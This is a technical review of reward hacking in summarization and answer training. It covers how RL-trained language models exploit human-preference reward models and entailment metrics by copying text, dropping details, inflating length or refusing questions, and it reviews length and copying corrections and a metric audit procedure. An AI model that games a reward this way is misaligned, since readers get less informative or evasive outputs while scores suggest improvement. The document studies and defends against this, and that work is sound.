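Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. Labelers working through Scale AI saw a text with four summaries and picked the best one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to raise the reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The labelers kept judging new summaries during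 training, and the researchers regularly retrained the reward model on their choices. The main systems used 60,000 choices each and started from GPT-2 with no training in summarization. Other systems first had supervised training on the reference summaries.

The researchers measured how often each system copied whole sentences. They themselves also checked 30 summaries from each system on each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported all its statements. The copying rates for the first two rows appear only in a chart in the paper.

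| Training | Whole sentences copied, Reddit | Whole sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | – | – | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human choices only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The systems trained only on human choices copied nearly everything and were by far the most accurate. The supervised systems paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together.

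Labelers preferred the copying system to the human references for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. They also preferred it to the system with both kinds of training, by 80 to 20 on Reddit and 74 to 26 on news. ROUGE ranked these two systems in the opposite order on both datasets. Labelers preferred lead-3 (the first three sentences of the text) to the copying system in 55 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 60 per cent on news.

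The copying was selective. On Reddit, 28 per cent of the main system's summaries began with the first three words of the post, but for posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay", only 0.2 per cent did. Plain GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the selectivity does not show that the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copied text.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model was too weak to prevent the growth of copying. The researchers scaled the reward so that scores for the starting model's summaries had a standard deviation of 1. About 10 per cent of plain GPT-2's news summaries already began with the article's first three words. If training had produced only summaries like these, the penalty would have been 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

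### Why the labelers chose copies

Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers were instructed to mark down a summary for including information that was not in the source, but the instructions did not mention copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time before fine-tuning, and its copied text was accurate, so the labelers' choices reinforced copying.

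The researchers did not think this could explain why labelers so strongly preferred copies to human-written summaries. They suspected that some labelers were mainly checking whether the text was copied, which is much quicker than judging a summary. Since labelers' choices went into training as they arrived, a careless labeler could affect the reward model before anyone noticed.

Agreement rates are weak evidence that the labelers used a shortcut. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two labelers agreed 46 per cent of the time, two researchers 61 per cent, and a labeler and a researcher 38 per cent. This pattern would appear if the labelers shared a rule that the researchers did not follow, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out chance.

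Lead-3's success on news is unsurprising, because journalists put the main points first and *SummEval*'s experts also rated it above the references. Reddit posts have no such convention, yet labelers preferred a post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97 per cent of the time. Some of those summaries were probably poor, but it is hard to believe that nearly all were worse than the opening of the post. In Stiennon and colleagues' later data, choosing the summary with more copying matched a rater's choice at most 58 per cent of the time, so people rating summaries need not strongly prefer copies.

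### Why an entailment reward favours short copies

A faithfulness metric can replace the labelers. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a classifier that estimates the probability that an article supports a summary. Their main dataset was XSum, in which the system writes the opening sentence of a BBC article from the rest of the text. Opening sentences often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article, and earlier work found that the remaining text fully supported only 20 per cent of them. Supervised training on XSum therefore teaches a system to add unsupported details.

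The researchers started from such a supervised system and trained it with this reward for a summary *y* of an article *x*:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{supported}\mid x,y) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

where the second term is again the penalty for drifting and α sets its weight.

Suppose a summary makes *k* separate claims, and the classifier accepts each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. Then

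$$\log P(\text{supported}) = k\log q$$

Since *q* is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so every claim lowers the reward. A model can score better by making fewer claims or by copying, which raises *q*. A sentence copied from the article is almost always faithful to it, and the classifier only has to match the words. A paraphrase may contain an error, or the classifier may fail to recognize a correct one. A short copied sentence therefore scores well even if it tells the reader little.

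Recall cannot fall as words are added, so a recall reward tends to lengthen summaries where an entailment reward tends to shorten them.

The penalty limits how far training can go in this direction. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the best possible system under a reward with this kind of penalty. For the entailment reward, it becomes

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\times P(\text{supported}\mid x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

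Training multiplies the starting model's probability for each summary by the classifier's probability of accepting it, raised to an exponent set by α. Roit and colleagues used α = 0.2 and α = 0.1, which give exponents of 4 and 9. In an invented example, the classifier accepts a copied claim with probability 0.995 and a reworded one with probability 0.95.

| Summary | Probability that all claims pass | Weight at α = 0.2 | Weight at α = 0.1 |
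|---|---|---|---|
| One copied claim | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Four copied claims | 0.980 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| One reworded claim | 0.950 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Four reworded claims | 0.815 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

At α = 0.1, training makes the single copied claim about six times as likely as before, relative to the four reworded ones. But the weight multiplies the starting probability, so a model that almost never copies whole sentences before training will still rarely copy them afterwards. The easiest way for such a model to improve may be to leave out details. The effect of the starting model may also explain why Ziegler and colleagues' systems copied much less when they had supervised training first.

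### What entailment training changed

Roit and colleagues' results on XSum fit this account. Three raters answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries per system. The last three columns give the shares of answers in which raters judged the summary to be fully supported by the article, to capture the main idea, and to be concise, respectively.

| Training | Accepted by classifier | Coverage | Density | Length | Supported | Main idea | Concise |
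|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 0.69 | 0.79 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Entailment, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 0.75 | 0.98 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

With the weaker penalty, summaries became 18 per cent shorter, while copying increased only slightly. Dividing density by coverage gives the average length of the fragment that a copied word belongs to, which rose from about 1.15 words to 1.31. The trained system used more of the article's vocabulary but hardly any of its phrases. Roit and colleagues suggest that coverage rose because the system removed invented details, which often use words not in the article.

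The system doesn't seem to have improved its score by exploiting the classifier, since the classifier's acceptance rate rose by 31 percentage points and the share of rater answers that called the summaries supported rose by 29. The classifier was still far too lenient. Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected in the α = 0.1 group, 28 had only a small unsupported addition, such as a name or a job title. The classifier had accepted most of these 28, and training on its score cannot remove errors it does not detect.

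The ratings are less informative about what the shorter summaries lost, because raters were not asked whether a useful detail was missing. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the system dropped a detail, and in 13 it used a vaguer description. One summary reported arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park, and the later version mentioned only the arrests. A rater could still say that the later version captures the main idea, and would probably find it more concise.

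Roit and colleagues relied on the penalty and on large models to keep summaries from becoming trivial. Their main system had 11 billion parameters. A model with 220 million parameters, trained with the same settings as the α = 0.2 version, learned to write summaries half as long as the references. They suggest that the penalty is more effective with a larger starting model because it gives lower probabilities to uninformative summaries.

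The effect of entailment training depends on how many summaries the classifier accepts beforehand. In their results on Reddit posts, the classifier already accepted 94 per cent of the supervised system's summaries, which left little to gain. Entailment training raised density only from 3.9 to 4.1 and shortened the summaries by about one word.

### Searching for the highest-scoring summary

A developer can raise a metric's score without any training. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that a reference-free metric needs only a source and a candidate text. Both are available while a system is in use, so anyone can search for the text with the highest score. The paper argues that such a metric is in effect a summarizer itself, and that no other summarizer can score higher on it.

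They tested this with QuestEval, a question-answering metric. Starting with an empty summary, they repeatedly added whichever article sentence raised the score most, until the summary reached a set number of sentences. On both SummEval and REALSumm, the resulting summaries scored higher than those of every system in the dataset. On REALSumm, they were also among the worst by ROUGE-2. They had no human ratings of these summaries, so ROUGE-2 is the experiment's only evidence that the summaries were poor, and the human references it relies on are also flawed.

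These summaries contained only copied sentences because the search considered nothing else. The experiment shows that copying can be enough to get the top QuestEval score, but it doesn't show that QuestEval scores a copied sentence higher than an accurate paraphrase. In a second test, the researchers used QuestEval to pick the best of several candidates written by BART, a neural system that can reword. Those summaries also outscored every system in the datasets, so high scores don't require pure copying.

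The translation results show more clearly how such a search can go wrong. One of the tested metrics scores a translation by its probability under a translation model. For a German sentence about a man with a bad hangover, the search produced "he has only one powerful cat", because the German word for hangover also means tomcat. The metric scored this well above the correct human translation.

Deutsch and colleagues also used the QuestEval extracts as substitute references. The systems' average ROUGE-2 scores against these extracts correlated with their average QuestEval scores at 0.85 on SummEval and 0.83 on REALSumm. The researchers conclude that using the metric is roughly equivalent to measuring similarity to the summaries it scores highest. But these correlations are only system-level, so the result is consistent with their argument but adds little support.

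### Copying in recent training

Newer faithfulness metrics still tend to give copied text higher scores. *GenerationPrograms* (2025), which presents a method for writing answers with citations, compared several ways of summarizing retrieved documents. Extractive summaries got the highest average faithfulness scores from MiniCheck, and abstractive ones got the highest ROUGE-L scores against the correct answers. Extracting text first and then rewriting it kept faithfulness almost as high and improved ROUGE-L.

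Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured copying before and after training on such a metric. They studied long answers to questions, not summaries, but the task is similar, because the model has to base its answer on passages it receives with the question. The reward was the share of the answer's sentences that a version of MiniCheck accepted. Write ρ for the share of sentences that are copied, *s*ᶜ for the share of copied sentences that pass and *s*ᵃ for the share of the model's own sentences that pass. Then

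$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Human annotators labelled 1.9 per cent of copied sentences and 12.2 per cent of other sentences in one dataset as unsupported. At these rates, raising the copied share from 30 to 80 per cent increases the reward from 0.91 to 0.96, although the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

The table shows what happened when Pham and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model. Words count as copied if they are part of a run of at least five words from the passages. The last column shows how often the answer contained the known correct facts.

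| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Refusals | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for drifting | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Without either penalty, the copied share of each answer nearly doubled, but the amount of copied text fell. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 29 copied words per answer before training and 10 afterwards, while the model's own words fell from about 45 to 4. One safe sentence is enough for the full reward, and adding another can only lower it, so the best strategy is to copy a short passage, as expected from the entailment example.

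The penalty for drifting kept copying at its original level but more than doubled how often the model refused to answer. The penalty for copying led the model to refuse most questions. A refusal contains little for the checker to reject, so refusing is another safe way to score well. These results come from a preprint on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

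In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) took pairs of very similar summaries of the same text, kept the pairs on which two faithfulness metrics agreed, and used direct preference optimization to train models to favour the higher-scoring summary. On XSum, this raised BART's average AlignScore from 61.9 to 86.6. Newer language models, which started above 80, gained less than 3 points.

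ROUGE-L fell in every case. A ChatGPT judge rated the starting versions above the trained systems on overall quality in seven of eight cases. Its explanations favoured the extra detail in the older summaries, while the new ones had dropped details that carried a risk of error. Ye and colleagues call some of this detail unnecessary. Their main results include no measure of copying, so some of BART's large gain could come from copying. Using similar pairs should limit this effect but may not remove it. When Pham and colleagues applied the same training method to pairs with nearly equal copying, the copied share still rose from 38.8 to 44.9 per cent.

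### Telling a gain from an exploit

More copying can be useful. Someone who needs the terms of a contract or the dose of a medicine may be better off with the original sentence than with a paraphrase that might be wrong. Some researchers increase copying on purpose. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) trains a model to give answers that copy heavily from the supplied text, so that it relies on that text even when it conflicts with what the model learned earlier.

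*BLooP* (2026) makes a similar trade without training, by promoting word pairs from the source while a language model writes a summary. It reports better faithfulness in human evaluation and automatic metrics, with no loss of readability. The summaries contained fewer new phrases, but a slightly larger share of those phrases also appeared in the references. The paper takes this as evidence that the method copies selectively, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns the phrases that were not copied. A better test would be whether the copied passages contain the article's main points.

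Because accuracy alone cannot show whether training has improved a system's writing, Pham and colleagues measure the error rate of the sentences that a model writes rather than copies. This rate may fall because the model has become better at stating what the source supports or because it leaves out difficult statements, so they also count its supported sentences. When they changed the reward to give credit only for supported, informative sentences that were not copied, the median error rate fell by 38 per cent and the number of supported sentences rose by 46 per cent.

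In Ziegler and colleagues' results, training on human choices raised the number of accurate news summaries from 6 to 29 out of 30 for a system that learned to copy, but only from 19 to 20 for one that started from supervised training and mostly used its own words. On Reddit, the second system's count rose from 8 to 11. With 30 summaries per system, neither of these small increases is distinguishable from chance. Readers got more accurate summaries from the copying system, but there is little sign that the training improved paraphrasing.

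Those readers did not necessarily get better summaries, since even a fully copied summary can mislead when its sentences lose their context. Researchers could test this by giving one group a copied summary and another a carefully reworded one with the same content, then checking what each group believes about the article. If readers of the copied version make fewer mistakes, giving it a higher reward is justified. If both groups do equally well but the copied version still gets a higher reward, training on that reward will increase copying without benefiting readers.

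## Rewards and evaluation methods that control for length and copying

Researchers have built corrections for length and copying into human evaluation, reward models and training rewards. Each correction depends on an assumption about how much length or copying should count, and fails where that assumption is wrong.

### Counting facts and charging for length

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, built the RoSE benchmark by giving raters a narrower task than scoring a whole summary. They split each human-written reference summary into atomic content units (ACUs), short statements that each contain one fact, and crowd workers checked which units appeared in a system's summary. Agreement between workers (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.76, compared with 0.22 when workers rated a summary's coverage of the article from 1 to 5.

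Because the ACU score, the share of units found, is a form of recall, Liu and colleagues also calculate a normalized score, in which |*S*| and |*R*| are the lengths of the summary and the reference:

$$\text{nACU} = e^{\min\left(0,\ \frac{1-|S|/|R|}{\alpha}\right)} \times \text{ACU}$$

A summary no longer than its reference keeps its full score, and a longer one loses a share of its score that grows with the excess length. The researchers chose α so that the score no longer correlated with length. The table shows seven of the 12 systems they tested on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, with ranks in brackets.

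| System | Words | ACU | nACU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRLSum | 70.6 | 44.6 (1) | 36.1 (2) |
| GSum | 77.6 | 44.5 (2) | 34.9 (4) |
| BRIO | 69.6 | 44.0 (3) | 37.2 (1) |
| MatchSum | 75.0 | 42.5 (4) | 33.7 (7) |
| BRIO-Ext | 73.7 | 41.7 (5) | 33.6 (9) |
| GOLD | 60.7 | 38.1 (10) | 33.8 (6) |
| GLOBAL | 55.5 | 36.4 (12) | 34.1 (5) |

GLOBAL ranks last by ACU but fifth by nACU, which normalizes ACU for length. GLOBAL and GSum have nearly the same ROUGE-1 F1 (45.2 and 45.5), although GSum's summaries are 40 per cent longer. Across the 12 published averages, summary length correlates at 0.76 with ACU and at 0.06 with nACU.

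The normalization in effect penalizes extra words that add too few matched units. A reference has about 11 units in 55 words. Among the 12 systems, ten extra words go with about 0.4 more matched units. The published averages imply an α of roughly 2, and at that value ten extra words raise the nACU of a typical long summary only if they add at least about 0.4 units. The two figures agree because the researchers chose α to cancel the correlation between score and length. A system therefore gets no credit for extra words that are only as useful as the average extra word. If the longer systems were better because their summaries contained more information, nACU would not show that advantage.

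Including an important fact that the reference leaves out makes a summary longer without raising its score. Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality, which avoids having to decide how much to penalize each added word.

The choice of human rating also changes which metrics look good. On 100 of the articles, workers rated summaries once with the article in view and once without it. The system averages from the two tasks correlated with each other at 0.93 and with length at 0.88 and 0.83. Workers who could read the article apparently still relied on general preferences, including one for longer text. The table gives Kendall's tau between metrics and two kinds of human rating. QAEval is a question-answering metric, and Lite³Pyramid automates a check of content units.

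| Metric | Ratings with the article in view | nACU |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | −0.18 | 0.49 |
| chrF | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| QAEval | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Lite³Pyramid | 0.67 | 0.12 |

With 12 systems, tau between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the true correlations behind the small values could all be zero. But the two measures rank the metrics in nearly opposite order, so a developer who picked the best metric by one measure would pick one of the worst by the other.

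Length does not explain every preference. GPT-3's summaries averaged 69.5 words, the same as BART's, but workers rated them higher both with the article (3.76 against 3.52) and without it (3.72 against 3.58). GPT-3's summaries also contained fewer of the reference's facts, with an ACU score of 0.27 against BART's 0.37.

### Comparing faithfulness at the same level of copying

To account for copying, *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) compares a system with controls that copy equally often. To build the controls, they sorted the training examples by the coverage of the references, split them into quarters and trained one BART model on each quarter. None of the four models has a special mechanism for faithfulness, so together they show how much faithfulness a system can gain just by copying more. A method that improves faithfulness beyond that should lie above the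 curve that joins them on a plot of faithfulness against copying.

The researchers used Gigaword, where the system writes a headline from a news story's first sentence, and WikiHow, where it writes one sentence for a paragraph of instructions. Three annotators judged each system's summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, the four controls ranged from one with 50 per cent coverage that was 72 per cent faithful to one with 87 per cent coverage that was 89 per cent faithful.

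They tested two published methods. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model finds very hard to predict. The other method trains only on reference words that the DAE metric accepts as supported. Their own selector takes one summary from each of the four control models and returns the one that copies least among those that a retrained FactCC accepts. In the table, "gap" is the distance from the curve in percentage points, calculated by drawing straight lines between the controls. (The paper's table of controls seems to have the two WikiHow columns swapped, and the gaps assume the order in its other tables.)

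| System | Gigaword: coverage | Faithful | Gap | WikiHow: coverage | Faithful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1 | 83.3 | −3.8 | 82.8 | 86.9 | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | −0.6 | 84.9 | 87.8 | −0.9 |
| DAE training | 78.2 | 86.3 | −1.2 | 84.2 | 88.8 | +0.3 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | +2.5 | 78.7 | 87.8 | +1.2 |

The two published methods, Loss Truncation and DAE training, both beat ordinary BART, but Loss Truncation is below the curve on both datasets and DAE training is above it only on WikiHow. The selector is the only method above the curve on both. The margins are small. With 200 articles, each faithfulness figure has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, and the paper gives ordinary BART's WikiHow score as 88.3 in one table and 86.9 in another, so DAE training's 0.3-point margin is not evidence of an improvement.

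Ladhak and colleagues' Gigaword figures do not support their conclusion that most of the published gains come from extra copying. Loss Truncation is 3.8 points more faithful than ordinary BART, but moving along the curve from 76.1 to 79.6 per cent coverage would add only 0.6 points. Most of the gain comes from closing the gap between ordinary BART and the curve.

Averaging may explain part of that gap, because the curve flattens towards the top. Suppose a system behaved like the second control model on 41 per cent of articles and like the fourth on the rest. Its coverage would equal ordinary BART's, but it would be 85.2 per cent faithful, 2 points below the curve. A system that copies unevenly can therefore look worse than the controls without being worse at any level of copying. Comparing summaries one by one at equal coverage would avoid this.

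The controls must also differ only in how much they copy, but on WikiHow they differ in the length of their training summaries too. References average 7.6 words in the most abstractive quarter and 5.5 in the most extractive, so the models that copy more learned from shorter summaries, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong. On Gigaword, the lengths are nearly equal. The method also needs references that vary in how much they copy. Coverage misses some differences in copying that density would show.

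The same control models would be useful for testing metrics. Gigant and colleagues wanted to score them with their own metric to see how copying affects its scores, but the data were not available at the time.

### Length penalties and targets

In training, the simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added such a penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a system on human choices without a separate reward model. Let *w* be the chosen summary of a pair and *l* the rejected one. Training minimizes

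$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(l)}+\alpha\left(|w|-|l|\right)\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, β controls how closely the system stays to its starting point and α is the penalty per token. If the chosen summary is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the choice, and the pair teaches the system less.

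They tested the method on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data, where chosen summaries average 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. Despite this small difference, ordinary DPO led to summaries about twice as long. The penalty brought lengths back close to those of the starting system. When GPT-4 compared the outputs with the summaries that raters had chosen, the penalized systems won slightly less often than ordinary DPO systems, but the difference was not statistically significant. At equal average length, the penalized systems had a win rate close to 15 per cent higher than ordinary DPO systems kept short by a large β, which holds back every kind of change.

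The size of α strongly affects how much each pair counts at the start of training, when a pair's weight is σ(−α(|*w*| − |*l*|)). With α at 0.05, the weight is 0.38 if people chose the summary that was 10 tokens longer and 0.62 if they chose the shorter one. With α at 0.5, the largest value that Park and colleagues tried on this data, the weights are 0.007 and 0.993, so nearly all pairs in which people chose the longer summary have almost no effect at first.

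A target penalizes summaries that are too short as well. The reward that Li and colleagues used to keep news and science summaries to length is

$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}}-L|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

The length term equals 1 at the target length and 0.02 at five times the target. An empty summary still gets 0.37, the same as a summary twice the target length, so the term protects against overlong summaries better than against empty ones. Li and colleagues set the target from a small validation set. A fixed target assumes that every source needs about the same number of words, which is doubtful when some sources contain much more information than others.

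*Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* compares two length penalties used to train a model to shorten job descriptions. One falls to zero once a summary is short enough, and the other applies at every length. The continuous penalty worked better when the researchers tried to remove 94 per cent of the text, probably because it always gave the model something to learn from. For the same reason, it keeps rewarding cuts after the summary has reached a useful length.

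Summaries can become longer during training even with a length penalty. *SUMONE* trains with such a penalty, but on software tasks its summaries grew from 23 to 31 per cent of the length of the agent histories they replaced. Agents using the summaries solved 51 per cent of the tasks before the model was trained and 59 per cent afterwards. The comparison does not show whether better content or more text caused the gain, but task success is a good check on the reward because padding does not help an agent fix a program.

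Chatbots show larger effects. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards within each group kept it at 1,178, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers grew early in training and shrank later. Chat answers can grow far more than summaries with a word limit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to summarization.

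### Reward models that separate length from quality

A penalty leaves the reward model as it is. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to take length out of the reward model itself, again for chatbots. Their model computes two scores from the same internal representation of an answer, a quality score *Q* and a length score *Λ*. It learns human choices from the sum *Q* + *Λ*. An extra loss pushes length into one of the two scores:

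$$\left|\operatorname{corr}(Q,\text{length})\right| - \operatorname{corr}(\Lambda,\text{length})$$

A further term keeps the two scores from using the same features. After training, the developer discards *Λ* and uses *Q* as the reward.

Kendall's tau between reward and length fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01, while accuracy on human choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. This looks like a complete success, but the researchers also split the test pairs by length:

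| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People chose the longer answer in 66 per cent of the pairs. Calculated from these figures, the rate was about 78 per cent for the ordinary model and about 73 per cent for ODIN. When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still chose the longer one more than half the time.

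A reward with no overall correlation with length can do this because the loss calculates the correlation separately for the chosen and rejected answers in a batch, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. The loss removes the tendency to score prompts with long answers higher, but it does not directly stop the model from preferring the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the preference that training and best-of-*N* selection depend on. Some of that preference may be justified, because individual choices are noisy and most people may prefer the longer answer in more than 66 per cent of pairs.

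ODIN still helped in training. Across many training runs, systems trained with ODIN generally received higher judge scores than systems of equal average length trained with an ordinary reward model, even with a length penalty. In a small blind study with eight students, people also preferred ODIN's answers at matched average lengths.

Later methods are variations on the same idea. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) models the reward as quality plus a constant times length, and balances the lengths in the training sample. *CoLD* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, describes two other methods. Adaptive length bias mitigation separates a length reward from a quality reward and recombines them according to the question, which allows for questions that need long answers. Local regression estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it from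 the reward.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a local regression of this kind on current reward models. On a set of chat prompts, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, the corrected rewards all favoured longer answers.

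### How a correction goes too far

Most of these methods estimate how much the reward rises with length and remove that rise. Stiennon and colleagues do this with a length regression, and Guo and Vosoughi do it with a Bayesian adjustment. But part of the rise is legitimate, because extra words often carry content.

In an invented example, ten extra words usually add content worth 0.10 rating points, and the reward model adds an unearned 0.05. The reward therefore rises by 0.15 per ten words. A developer who removes the whole rise gives an addition worth *v* points a reward of

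$$v + 0.05 - 0.15 = v - 0.10$$

The right correction would have subtracted 0.05. Under the developer's correction, adding a ten-word fact worth 0.08 lowers the reward, even though it improves the summary. Training will teach the model to omit this fact and every other fact worth less than the average per word. If the developer then estimates the slope again on the new, denser summaries, the average value per word may be even higher, and the updated correction would lead the model to omit still more facts.

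An empty summary can even get the highest reward. Under a linear length penalty, this happens when the penalty for each sentence exceeds what the sentence adds to the reward. The risk is greatest with faithfulness metrics, because an entailment reward can shorten summaries even without a length penalty.

Penalizing length can reduce accuracy in chat training. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the share of correct answers to open factual questions also fell, from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

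The researchers say the confidence arises because hedging takes words and reward models score confident answers higher. A summarizer under the same pressure could save words by cutting "police suspect" or "allegedly". The summary would then be unfaithful, but a developer who measured only length would count it as an improvement.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set, even one that includes true quality ratings, can always distinguish a successful correction from an over-correction or from one that moves the problem to another feature. This is because the result of training depends on the starting model as well as the reward. For example, a reward that slightly favours confident phrasing does little harm if the starting model never writes that way and much more if it often does, but the test set is identical in both cases. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting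 reward bias, and none was published with the evidence needed to rule out these failures.

### Auditing a metric before using it as a reward

A practical audit based on these studies needs several hundred source texts, the system the developer plans to train and a second system from a different model family. Sample size matters because, according to Liu and colleagues, human evaluation of 100 articles has only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a difference between systems 1 to 2 ROUGE points apart.

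**Measure within-input correlations.** Each system writes about eight summaries of every text, and people rate a sample of them without knowing the metric's scores. The developer then calculates the metric's within-input correlations with the ratings, length and density. The correlation with length predicts what GRPO will do. GRPO weights summary *k* by its standardized reward within the group, *A*ₖ. These weights sum to zero, so in a group of *G* summaries the total pressure on length is

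$$\sum_k A_k L_k = \sum_k A_k\left(L_k-\bar L\right) = G\, r\,\sigma_L$$

where *r* is the correlation between reward and length in the group and σ with subscript *L* is the standard deviation of length. If *r* is positive, training lengthens the output. *Cliff* (2026) derives a version of this for mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and the output grows only if correct answers are longer. There, growth reflects real success. A summarization metric offers no such guarantee, so the developer should compare *r* with the correlation between human ratings and length, allowing for noise in the ratings. The metric fails this step if it has almost no within-input correlation with the ratings, or if it follows length or density much more closely than they do.

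From the same summaries, the developer picks matched pairs, each for one text and differing by no more than about 5 per cent in length and 10 per cent in density, and asks people which summary is better. A metric that agrees with them about half the time does no better than chance once length and copying are controlled. The developer should also compare the metric's agreement rate with how often two people agree. The developer should then split unmatched pairs, as Chen and colleagues did, by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter summary, and do the same for density. A large difference in the metric's accuracy between the two groups is a warning even if its overall correlation with length is zero.

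To test a metric, a developer can sample *N* summaries of each article, for *N* of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and keep the one with the highest metric score. The developer then plots the kept summaries' average metric score, length, extractive density and blind human rating against *N*. Raters should see the article but not *N*. Because their ratings may favour length, other workers should count how many of the article's main facts each summary contains and how many of its uncopied statements the article doesn't support.

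A language-model judge should not replace human raters. When Gehrmann had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether articles supported their summaries, the two models agreed 89 per cent of the time, while human raters agreed 73 per cent. The models apparently relied on similar features, so a second model judge may repeat the first one's errors.

If the metric is sound, ratings should rise with *N* by about as much as the best-of-*N* formula predicts. These patterns would count as failure:

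| What happens as *N* grows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Metric and length rise, ratings stay level or fall | The metric rewards length |
| Metric and density rise, ratings stay level or fall | The metric rewards copying |
| Metric rises, length and the number of main facts fall | The metric rewards saying little, or a length correction is too strong |
| Metric, length and ratings rise, but matched pairs are near chance | The gain comes only from length and will stop when extra words stop helping |

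A metric that passes should also go through a short training run, with the same four averages plotted against training steps, because training can move a system much further than best-of-64 selection. If the developer corrects the metric after a failure, for example by adding a length penalty, the audit has to start again with both systems, because the corrected metric may fail in the opposite direction.
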